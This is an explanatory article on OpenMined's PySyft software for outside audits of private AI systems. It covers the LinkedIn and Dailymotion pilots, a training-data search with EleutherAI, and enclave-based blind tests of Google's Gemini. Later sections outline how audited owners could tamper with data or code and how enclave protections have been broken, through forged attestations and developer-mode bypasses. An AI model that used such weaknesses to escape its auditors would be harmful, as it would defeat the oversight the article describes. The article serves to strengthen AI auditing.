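# OpenMined's infrastructure for outside audits of proprietary AI systems

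## Deciding what an outside audit must reveal and what it must hide

OpenMined is an American nonprofit that develops open-source software for studying data and AI systems that their owners keep private. Its main product is PySyft, a Python library with which a company or public body (the owner) can let an outside researcher, nonprofit or government institute (the auditor) run agreed code on a model or dataset that the auditor never sees. Researchers used PySyft in 2023 to study the recommendation systems of the video platform Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn. In 2026 two organisations used it to test a Google DeepMind model with questions hidden from Google.

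The software addresses what OpenMined calls the external access problem. An auditor may want to know whether a recommender pushes extremist videos, or whether a chatbot treats some users worse than others. The evidence is in user logs, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, accept that the owner has legitimate reasons not to release any of it, namely users' privacy, the security of the system and the value of trade secrets. They note that research teams given access typically had to sign long legal agreements, work in a secure building or accept tight limits on what they could ask. OpenMined's 2023 guide, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, describes the opposite problem, that the few auditors who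 get access often get more than their question requires.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. An owner who sees the questions beforehand can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has mostly overlooked the auditor's need for secrecy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the old choice from Google's perspective, in which either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the company hands over the weights.

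### Three older routes

Before PySyft, an auditor could take a copy of the model, visit the owner's premises, or use an API the owner had built. OpenMined described the drawbacks of these methods in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, its entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques.

A copy gives the auditor the most freedom, but owners like this option least because a confidentiality agreement is almost impossible to enforce once the auditor has the files. The auditor also needs hardware and engineering time to run a large model, and the owner may keep changing the version its customers use, so that the audited copy resembles it less and less.

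The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers show how strict a visit can be. A researcher with special sworn status enters the building without electronics, does the analysis on a secure computer, hands the code to an employee and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, the employee runs the code and sends the researcher the results. This protects the data well, but it restricts the work to people who can travel, can pass the checks and will accept the owner's rules and timetable.

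An API is cheaper and can serve many researchers at once, but the owner decides in advance which questions they can use it to answer. If an audit needs a feature the API lacks, the owner can decline to add it because it would cost too much to build.

In OpenMined's alternative, the owner keeps the assets and the auditor writes the question as code, which the owner reads and approves or refuses. The parties still need a standard for what an approved answer may reveal.

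### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) proposes structured transparency, an idea that builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Her theory holds that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. For example, a secret ballot reveals the count without revealing how anyone voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without revealing what is inside.

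Two problems make it hard to control what an audit reveals. The first is the copy problem, which is that whoever receives information can technically do anything with it afterwards. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public dataset containing the faces of ordinary people. Its creators withdrew it after a controversy over its use, but copies stayed online and people kept publishing papers based on it. The second is the bundling problem, which is that proving one fact can mean disclosing others. Someone who shows a driver's licence to prove they are old enough to enter a bar also discloses everything else on the card. They couldn't show the date of birth alone, because it proves nothing without the rest. A trusted third party can get round both problems, but then somebody has to oversee another organisation that knows everything.

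Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which an invented example can illustrate. A consumer group wants to know whether a bank's credit-scoring model refuses one ethnic group more often than others with similar incomes. The bank holds the model and a log of 20,000 applications. The bank does not record ethnicity, but the national statistics office does. All three agree that the consumer group should receive a table of refusal rates by ethnic group and income band, and that nobody should learn anything more.

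*Input privacy* means that people can process information, or contribute to a joint computation, without seeing others' inputs. Without it, the consumer group would see applicants' incomes and court records and could copy the model. The statistics office would find out who had applied for credit. Perhaps worst of all, the bank would learn its applicants' ethnicity and could use it in scoring.

*Output privacy* means that the recipient of an answer should not be able to work backwards from it to the inputs. Suppose the consumer group asks how many applicants in one town the bank refused, and the answer is 41. It asks again, leaving out applicants over ninety, and the answer is 40. If the town had only one applicant over ninety, the group now knows that person was refused, although neither answer alone reveals this. Output privacy also matters for the bank's model, because an auditor who collects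 enough individual scores may be able to reconstruct the formula.

*Input verification* lets the recipient check where the inputs came from and that they are what the owner claims. Suppose the log holds 5,000 applicants from the group in question, and the bank refused 2,000 of them, or 40%, compared with 25% of everyone else. If the bank deletes 1,000 of those refusals before loading the log, the group's refusal rate falls to 1,000 in 4,000, or 25%, the same as for everyone else. The bank could also load a milder model than the one it uses on customers. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues later called this the edit problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Privacy makes it worse, because an auditor who cannot look at the log cannot notice that records are missing. OpenMined acknowledges that in its own simplest setup, the auditor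 has to trust that the assets are genuine.

*Output verification* is evidence that the agreed computation produced the answer. Even with a complete log and the right model, the bank could run different code or type in a figure it prefers.

*Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement. If the bank alone controls it, the bank can raise the minimum group size until the row that reflects badly on it drops out of the table. The consumer group, if given control, can go from requesting rates to requesting names. The statistics office has no stake in the finding but still needs a veto over the use of its records.

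Not every case needs all five. Trask and colleagues think verification is probably unnecessary for a study of household electricity use, because nobody involved gains by falsifying the data. A bank under investigation for discrimination would clearly gain by falsifying its data.

Several privacy-enhancing technologies (techniques for computing on data while limiting who learns what from it) supply the parts:

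- Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to results, which limits what they reveal about any one person, and so serves output privacy.
- A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read. It serves input privacy, and its attestation, a signed report of the software it is running, helps with output verification.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. It serves input privacy, and flow governance as well, because the parties can share control of the computation.
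- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, and serves input verification.

These tools enforce whatever terms the parties agree on. Trask and colleagues call them "morally agnostic" and point out that one can ask whom any ideal information flow is ideal for. In the invented case, the bank might agree to reveal only an overall refusal rate, with no breakdown by group. Good software would enforce those terms perfectly, and the audit would be unable to show whether refusal rates differed between groups.

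### How PySyft came to serve auditors

OpenMined dates from 2017, and its *PySyft* began as a library for "secure, private Deep Learning", according to an early readme. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) set out the design. PySyft extended PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, so that a developer could train a model on data held elsewhere, such as medical images in several hospitals. This is called federated learning, in which the data stay where they are and the model's updates are sent between machines. When developers sent data to another machine, they kept a pointer to it, and commands given to the pointer ran on that machine. They could also create pointers to data that they did not own and could not see.

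PySyft took 10.1 seconds to make ten passes over a small dataset of Boston house prices, 46 times as long as plain PyTorch, which took 0.22 seconds. At the strictest setting, differential privacy reduced a diabetes classifier's accuracy from 70.3% to 60.6%. Nothing in the code yet ensured that participants behaved honestly, so both kinds of verification were missing. *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), an outside review of such tools, described PySyft as a low-level framework for advanced users. It also reported that PySyft had no differential privacy, though the 2018 paper had described an implementation.

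By version 0.5, in 2021, the emphasis had moved, and Hall and colleagues presented Syft as a general way to compute on data that one does not own and cannot see, tying it explicitly to structured transparency. The data owner approved or denied each access request, by hand or through an automatic policy. In the paper's demonstration, one party obtained predictions about images from another party's model, with part of the computation done on encrypted data. Moving more of the model's layers to the data owner's side cut the time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds but exposed more of the model to theft.

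Moving from training to auditing required little technical change. In both, code goes to the data and only an agreed product comes back, which is a trained model in training and a statistic or test score in an audit. Much of the demand for auditing seems to have come from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online platforms formed after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. Its members had negotiated at length over how outsiders might study recommendation algorithms. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter started the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes (CCIAO) to support OpenMined's work on tools for such studies. Auditors' questions vary too much for a fixed interface to cover, which favoured software that accepts whatever code the auditor writes. OpenMined now describes its work since 2017 as focused especially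 on outside oversight of AI. This slightly overstates the early focus on oversight, since the 2018 paper is about training and OpenMined's *for AI Auditors* dates the auditing work from 2020.

The server that holds an owner's assets and controls access to them, formerly called a "Domain server", is now called a Datasite. In the version 0.8.1 notes in OpenMined's *Releases*, the developers reported work on running auditors' custom code and warned that the software was not ready for pilots on private data without their help. The 2026 test of Google's model ran on version 0.10.x, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a comparison of tools for medical research, gives PySyft full marks for the owner's control over access and approvals. It also finds that PySyft does not keep versions of the code that researchers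 submit, and that a result, once retrieved, loses its connection to the request that produced it. That lost connection is a nuisance for an auditor who has to defend a published finding.

Auditing is one of several things OpenMined now does. OpenMined's *Building the public network for non-public information* describes the organization's aim as giving people insights from private data without a copy or direct access, and names medicine, climate and education alongside AI safety. OpenMined's *The missing layer for collective intelligence* now describes Syft as a "Federated AI Network". OpenMined has also returned to federated learning, its original purpose. A profile of *SyftBox*, its newer protocol for computing on scattered data, records a federated learning release in November 2025.

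### Who pays, and who wrote the evidence

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving with a multi-year commitment to the foundation's evaluation work. It also thanks Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Christchurch Call, Google, Microsoft, Twitter/X and Meta for early funding and support, without specifying which of them gave money. An auditor might want to examine the systems of the four companies on that list.

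Most of what is known about the pilots also comes from participants or supporters. Beers and Toner, who wrote the most readable account of two of them, both work at CSET. The UK government's page on the Christchurch pilot uses OpenMined's own text. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* comes from the two collaborators, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial run by OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, and all its authors are staff of those three bodies. The 2026 report has thirty authors, all from participating organisations. Fifteen list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined.

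This matters more for the broad conclusions than for the accounts themselves, which may still be correct. Anyone can also inspect PySyft's code. After the Christchurch pilot, for example, OpenMined wrote that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. The pilot involved four researchers and two platforms, both of which had agreed to take part.

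## Auditing a platform's data without seeing it

The four researchers in the Christchurch pilots used Setup 1, the simplest and cheapest of the five procedures in OpenMined's 2023 guide. The guide illustrates it with a toy example, a log of 100 exchanges with GPT-2, an early language model.

### From mock data to an approved answer

The owner first launches a Datasite and loads data into it. For a platform, this is usually impression data, meaning records of which items it showed to users. The owner chooses the period, the columns and how much of each session to include, and these choices limit what any later query can show. LinkedIn loaded only the top post in a user's feed for each session, so no query could show what its algorithm placed lower down. An auditor can see from the column names that a field is missing and ask for it, but a missing month or group of users is much harder to notice.

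The owner also uploads mock data, made-up records that the auditor can practise on. In OpenMined's toy example, the mock log has the same size, columns and data types as the real one, but invented values. The owner must decide how realistic to make the mock data. In *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) allow it to include a few real records or an old snapshot, which makes for better practice but discloses whatever those records contain.

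LinkedIn's auditors had the opposite problem, because their mock data was smaller than the real data and too tidy. Its values followed a bell curve, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. The auditors ran into unforeseen problems on the real data and had to make a series of further requests to learn what it looked like. Even so, Wagh and colleagues think nobody could have run the queries successfully without the mock data.

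The auditor then writes the code. Since they cannot browse the real records, they have to decide beforehand exactly which figure would answer their question. In the toy case, the auditor runs a hate-speech classifier over the model's responses and asks for toxicity scores. They test the code on the mock log, tie it to one named dataset and submit it. The test exposes typing errors that crash the code, but it may miss bad assumptions. For example, code that discards extreme values would do little harm to tidy mock data but could remove the heaviest users from the real log.

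Next the owner reviews the code and its purpose. Dailymotion's auditors submitted a topic, their code and an explanation of how the code would investigate that topic, and the company's data governance team reviewed every query. The reviewer must check that the output contains only what the parties agreed, because a function labelled "average score per algorithm" could also return one person's viewing history. Running the function on the mock data shows what kind of output it produces. The two sides can discuss changes by email or chat before the owner decides. If the reviewer misses a problem, the owner may discover it only after the auditor has the file. The owner might also wrongly refuse a harmless question, and the public will learn of that only if the auditor reports it.

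Finally, in the toy case, the owner runs the code on the real data, reviews the result and uploads it to the server for the auditor to download. The review gives the owner a last chance to catch a leak, but it also lets them withhold an embarrassing result. An automatic approval policy can replace the manual review. Either way, Setup 1 gives the auditor no proof that the result came from the agreed code, and OpenMined's guide leaves the question of faked results to later posts.

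### The Christchurch Call pilots

The CCIAO's launch statement of September 2022, reproduced in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), described a plan for about nine months of work costing about US$1.5 million. OpenMined would build the software and test it on synthetic data, and trusted partners would then try it on real datasets. New Zealand contributed money and coordination. Microsoft pledged $500,000 for research on privacy-enhancing technologies and the social effects of recommendation engines, according to its *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022).

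Twitter was to be the first test case. Its machine-learning ethics team had published a study of how the platform amplified political content, but could safely release only aggregate data, which limited other researchers' ability to replicate the findings. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* set out a plan to reproduce the findings on synthetic data with OpenMined's tools. The company hoped to share the actual data later.

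Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Luczak-Roesch (2022) wrote in *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone and the work was unlikely to happen. Beers and Toner nevertheless mention a "similar" collaboration with Twitter in the first phase, alongside LinkedIn's. OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and Wagh and colleagues report results from the same two. Most likely, Twitter helped launch the project and prepare the first test, but outside researchers never queried its real data through PySyft. Some of the synthetic-data work may have happened before the dismissals.

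The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, nearly fourteen months after the launch. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had said at the launch that it was looking for a different platform on which to test the tools. The next phase was still an aspiration in 2025, when Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) described participants as wanting to scale the project into a global research network.

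Three of the four outside researchers worked from the United States and one from Britain. The technical report on the pilots also has four authors, Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, and Wagh and colleagues' paper lists all four under OpenMined. Bandy was also an author of OpenMined's 2023 guide. If these four were the outside researchers, they were external to the platforms but had ties to the maker of the software. Their figures could still be right, but the pilots would be weaker evidence that researchers without such ties could do the same work unaided.

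### What the auditors found

LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows covering 18 industry categories. The auditors asked whether viewing activity was skewed across industries, and how the choice of recommendation algorithm affected the job advertisements people saw. They compared each industry's share of LinkedIn posts with its share of US employment, as reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Technology, finance and law had two to three times the share of posts that they had of employment, while service and government sectors were underrepresented by similar factors.

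Wagh and colleagues offer this as evidence that their method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". The evidence is weak, because a neutral algorithm would produce the same pattern if office workers used LinkedIn more than cleaners or bus drivers do. The auditors' comparison of two LinkedIn algorithms is more informative. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets an equal share of recommendations and approaches 1 when a single item gets them all. LinkedIn's AI ranker scored 0.31 and its traditional ranker 0.28, each ± 0.02, so any difference between them was small.

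Dailymotion provided 10 million recommendation records and an internal "suggestiveness score" that combined signals of violence and sexual content. The auditors asked whether the platform's algorithms amplified videos that were more suggestive, and how unequally the algorithms distributed recommendations. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

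Wagh and colleagues report that the main algorithm of the three, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two stayed below 0.5. This is consistent with Beers and Toner's summary, since an algorithm can recommend some highly suggestive videos without giving them more than their share. Readers can't check that summary, because neither paper reports how common such videos were in Dailymotion's catalogue or among its recommendations. The result also depends on Dailymotion's own scoring, so the audit would miss any violent video that the score missed. A score that combines sex and violence also provides little information about terrorist recruitment, the problem that led to the Christchurch Call.

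The main Dailymotion algorithm was far more unequal than LinkedIn's. Its Gini coefficient was 0.68, and the top 10% of videos received 75% of its recommendations. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* presents this as a difference in fairness between the platforms. But it describes LinkedIn's content as spread evenly "across users" and Dailymotion's as concentrated in a few videos, and these are different measures. LinkedIn's data also covered only the top post in each session.

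### Differential privacy and small groups

Accounts of the pilots differ on what protected the results. OpenMined's entry for the UK government's collection describes the queries in general as differentially private, with a privacy budget that the owner set and PySyft enforced. Wagh and colleagues report that LinkedIn required differential privacy, while Dailymotion chose to approve each query by hand. OpenDP, whose software LinkedIn's auditors used to add the noise, also attributes the requirement to LinkedIn alone. Wagh and colleagues do mention a "differentially private" Gini coefficient for Dailymotion, so the auditors may have added noise to that figure. Differential privacy therefore seems to have generally covered LinkedIn's results but Dailymotion's only in part, at most, and people at Dailymotion had to judge whether the other answers were safe to release.

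Differential privacy has an exact definition. Let M be a procedure that answers a query with some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's records. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person's records can raise the probability of any answer by at most about a tenth.

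The usual method for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one person can change the count. For example, an audit might count how often a platform recommended a certain kind of post.

If each person contributes at most one impression, Δ is 1, and at ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If one person can contribute up to 50 impressions, the standard deviation rises to about 707. That is a negligible 0.1% error on a true count of 700,000, but on a true count of 500 the typical error is larger than the count, and the published answer could easily be negative.

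The amount of noise depends on how much one person can contribute, not on the size of the dataset. If an auditor's question concerns only 500 of 70 million rows, the other rows don't make the answer more accurate. This seriously limits audits of extremist content, which may reach few people, and audits of how a system treats a small minority. In the earlier bank example, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hide the difference between 40 and 41 refusals, but it would also leave the count of 41 uncertain by about a third.

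Repeating the question does not solve this problem, because the privacy losses add up. With a total budget of 1, the auditor can ask ten questions at ε = 0.1 and then no more. If they use all ten on the same count and average the answers, the noise falls from 707 to about 224. Using the whole budget on one question lowers it to about 71, but that is still 14% of 500, and the auditor cannot ask a second question.

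The auditor could instead count each person only once, which brings the noise back to 14 at ε = 0.1. But the audit would then measure how many people saw such a post, without distinguishing someone who saw one from someone who saw fifty. That difference may be the main thing a study of radicalisation is meant to measure.

Poor mock data also does more harm under a budget. If an auditor in this example needs three queries to learn that the real data has long tails, only seven remain for the audit. The auditor also has to limit each person's contribution, and mock data without those tails may lead them to set the limit too low, which would truncate the heaviest users' data.

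LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query, but neither Wagh and colleagues nor OpenDP gives its value. They also do not specify whether the guarantee covered a single row or all the rows belonging to one person. Each row described one session, so a regular user could appear in many rows, and protecting only one row would be a much weaker guarantee. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes an earlier LinkedIn system for marketing analytics that gave the stronger guarantee, protecting each user's data as a whole, and enforced a strict budget. Without the pilot's settings, an outsider cannot judge how well the pilot protected LinkedIn's members or which smaller effects the noise could have hidden.

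### Searching a language model's training data

OpenMined and EleutherAI applied the same procedure to a different asset, the text used to train a language model. EleutherAI acted as the owner and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but some came from a non-public dataset in which the UK AI Safety Institute had collected a lot of material on three biological agents: *Bacillus subtilis* (a common soil bacterium), influenza and RSV (a respiratory virus). These were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens. The evaluator wanted to know whether the training data contained information about the three agents, without being able to read it.

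The evaluator practised on mock data and submitted code for a keyword search. The search ranks documents with TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it, inspected the flagged documents and released only a summary.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
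|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. For RSV, almost 90% of the flagged documents were false alarms, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents concerned products and reagents. EleutherAI points out that the aim was a yes-or-no answer, and one genuine document is enough for a "yes". A "no" would be much less reassuring from a search that misses 40% of the relevant documents.

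The collaborators could calculate these percentages only because they knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator in a real audit would have no such list, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before running it on someone else's data. The collaborators considered semantic search, which looks for meaning instead of exact words, but did not test it. They also did not test the model itself, so the study cannot show whether it had learned anything dangerous from the documents. EleutherAI could read the search terms in the code, which did no harm here but could undermine an audit that depends on surprise.

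### Incomplete or altered records

In all three cases the auditors had to trust that the owner had loaded the right data. Records could be missing because the owner deliberately deleted them, but also because the logging system failed or an export left out users of an old version of the app.

In OpenMined's guide, only Setups 3 to 5 add layers of verification. In 2025, Beers and Toner still described protection against deleted logs as something future setups could include. EleutherAI also lists proof that an evaluation ran on the promised data among the improvements still to make.

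An auditor can partly check the data by asking for the number of records per day and looking for gaps, or by comparing totals with figures the platform has published elsewhere. When the owner creates the log, it could also publish a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of the log. The hash would expose later changes to the log, but not records that were missing from the start.

An auditor might also open test accounts, note what the platform recommends to them and query the log for those impressions. Differential privacy would make one account hard to detect, because it keeps the answer almost the same whether or not one person's records are present. A hundred accounts, each counted once, would be clearly detectable above noise with a standard deviation of 14. But the owner would have to approve a query that singles them out, and the test would only catch deletions that affected those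 accounts.

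## Testing a closed model with questions its owner never sees

In the LinkedIn, Dailymotion and EleutherAI audits, the owner could read the auditor's code before running it. That would spoil many safety tests of a chatbot, because the code comes with the test questions. If the auditor sends the questions through the owner's API instead, they reach the owner's servers as plain text. The auditor can't check whether the owner keeps a promise not to log them, though Isaac and colleagues write that such promises have "long kept external test prompts confidential". In *Double Blind Evals*, the 2026 report on the Google pilots, Trask and colleagues cite a study that, on their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

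The auditor could avoid the API by running its own copy of the model, but owners rarely provide one. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

### How an enclave works

A secure enclave lets both sides send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into. Chip makers designed enclaves for a simpler case, in which a customer rents a computer from a cloud company they don't trust. The enclave is meant to stop the company from reading the customer's data in memory, or from running a different program and returning a false result.

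The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

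To show what software it is running, the enclave hashes each layer as it loads, from the firmware up to the application, and signs the list of hashes, which is called an attestation. The customer then needs to know which software each hash stands for. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file (a reproducible build), the customer can rebuild it, or have someone else do so, and compare the hashes. The customer also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The customer sends data only if the hashes and the random number match.

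The software also has to be safe. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the attestation. An enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its applications can send out very little. The lowest layers of firmware are closed source, so the customer has to trust the chip maker for those. Trask and colleagues conclude that the cloud company could break the guarantees only by colluding with the chip maker.

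### Two users who distrust each other

An audit has two users, who need protection from each other as well as from the cloud company. Protecting them is easy if both can read the whole program. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program, use the attestation to check that the enclave is running it, and each send in a balance. The program outputs which of them is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

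The owner and the auditor usually have secrets in their code too. The code that runs the model can reveal the model's design, and the grading code can reveal what the auditor is looking for. But if the auditor lets the owner run hidden code, that code might copy the test questions and send them out.

Even a secret model's code is largely a series of standard operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which come from public libraries like PyTorch. Under the proposed solution, the parties can draw up an allow-list of operations that cannot send data out of the enclave. The owner then redacts the secret parts of the code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts use only operations on the list. The auditor never learns how the owner combined those operations. Auditors can redact their grading code in the same way.

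This protects the questions but does not guarantee an honest test. Arithmetic alone can change a model's answers, so redacted code could make the model more cautious than the version the public uses. The code could also hide information about the questions in the model's output, which would reveal that information to the owner if the owner received the output.

The 2026 report sets out the whole procedure in seven steps:

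1. The owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, the auditor gathers the questions and the evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party requests the attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
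5. Each party uploads its private assets and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reviews the other's redacted code, along with the result of the allow-list check, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose when submitting the code.

None of these steps checks that the uploaded weights belong to the model the public uses. An auditor could partly check this by sending some unimportant questions to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the answers.

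### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried an earlier version of the procedure in 2024, using only public assets. They used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. Anthropic and the institute each ran a Datasite. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD's memory protection with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) that could work as an enclave.

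Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, according to the 2024 account by Trask and colleagues. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. That share would be higher in a real audit, since 5,000 questions take longer to run than five but need no more code review. But the test involved no real secrets, so the parties could skip the legal agreements they would otherwise need. According to the 2026 report, legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck.

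The researcher could see the model's whole design, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a commercial model. Participants also found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted a simple indicator, like the padlock icon in a web browser. Because nothing in the test was secret, it could not show whether either organisation would trust the system with sensitive assets.

### The Gemini pilots

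In 2026, outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that Google never saw. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched that January. It used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI ran its test on Google Cloud, in an enclave with one H100 GPU and Intel's TDX memory protection. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

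AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. OpenMined reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either evaluation. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the procedure works, but not how safe the model is. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said the organization took no payment for the work. It accepts API credits from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

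The partners call the model "frontier class", which is an overstatement. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available for 13 months when the partners announced the pilots. Its weights were still secret, but losing them would presumably have harmed Google much less than losing the weights of its newest model.

### How blind was Google?

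Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In the technical report they co-wrote, all three acknowledge several gaps in the evidence for this claim.

Gemini's code used some proprietary operations that do not exist in open-source libraries, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering work. So the auditor could not inspect all the code, and the allow-list could not cover all of it. The allow-list was meant to prove that hidden code could not send the prompts out, and there was no such proof for the code it did not cover.

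Auditors also could not fully verify the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can rebuild it and get the same hash. An auditor could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but had to trust that this version came from the public source code.

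Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google. This is especially important because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company, and here that company was also the one that was not supposed to see the questions.

The pilot therefore protected Google's weights better than it protected the prompts. AVERI had very little chance of getting the weights, which stayed on Google's machines, but the secrecy of the prompts still depended partly on Google's honesty. The pilot made an accidental leak much less likely because the prompts never passed through the ordinary API, where they might have been logged and later included in training data. It gave weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them, although that would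 have taken far more effort than reading API traffic.

Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup, but they don't give its reasons. AVERI staff member Carly Tryens makes its general case for enclaves in a pilot report. According to MINT Research's summary, she argues that auditing rules require security and privacy without explaining how to achieve them, and that enclaves offer a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. This is a good argument for running the pilot, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the uninspected code. AVERI may have judged that an imperfect enclave was better than an API through which Google would receive every prompt.

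### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have also broken the hardware's own protections. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX, which the Gemini pilot used, and on the AMD technology used in the 2024 rehearsal. On TDX, the researchers could even forge attestations. They disclosed it in September 2026 in coordination with both manufacturers. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker would rarely have but a cloud company always does. A cloud company could therefore break the guarantees on vulnerable hardware without the chip maker's help, contrary to what Trask and colleagues assume. There is no sign that Google did this.

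Other weaknesses lie in the software around the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user could check a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send data to a different, compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. PySyft also ties the two together, by including a fresh encryption key in the attestation, so its design needs testing against the same attack.

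Mistakes in setting up an enclave can be just as serious. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that runs AI models only in enclaves. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed the same flaw in another company's system. An auditor who approves an enclave after a short code review could easily miss such a flaw too.

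### Results that the public can check

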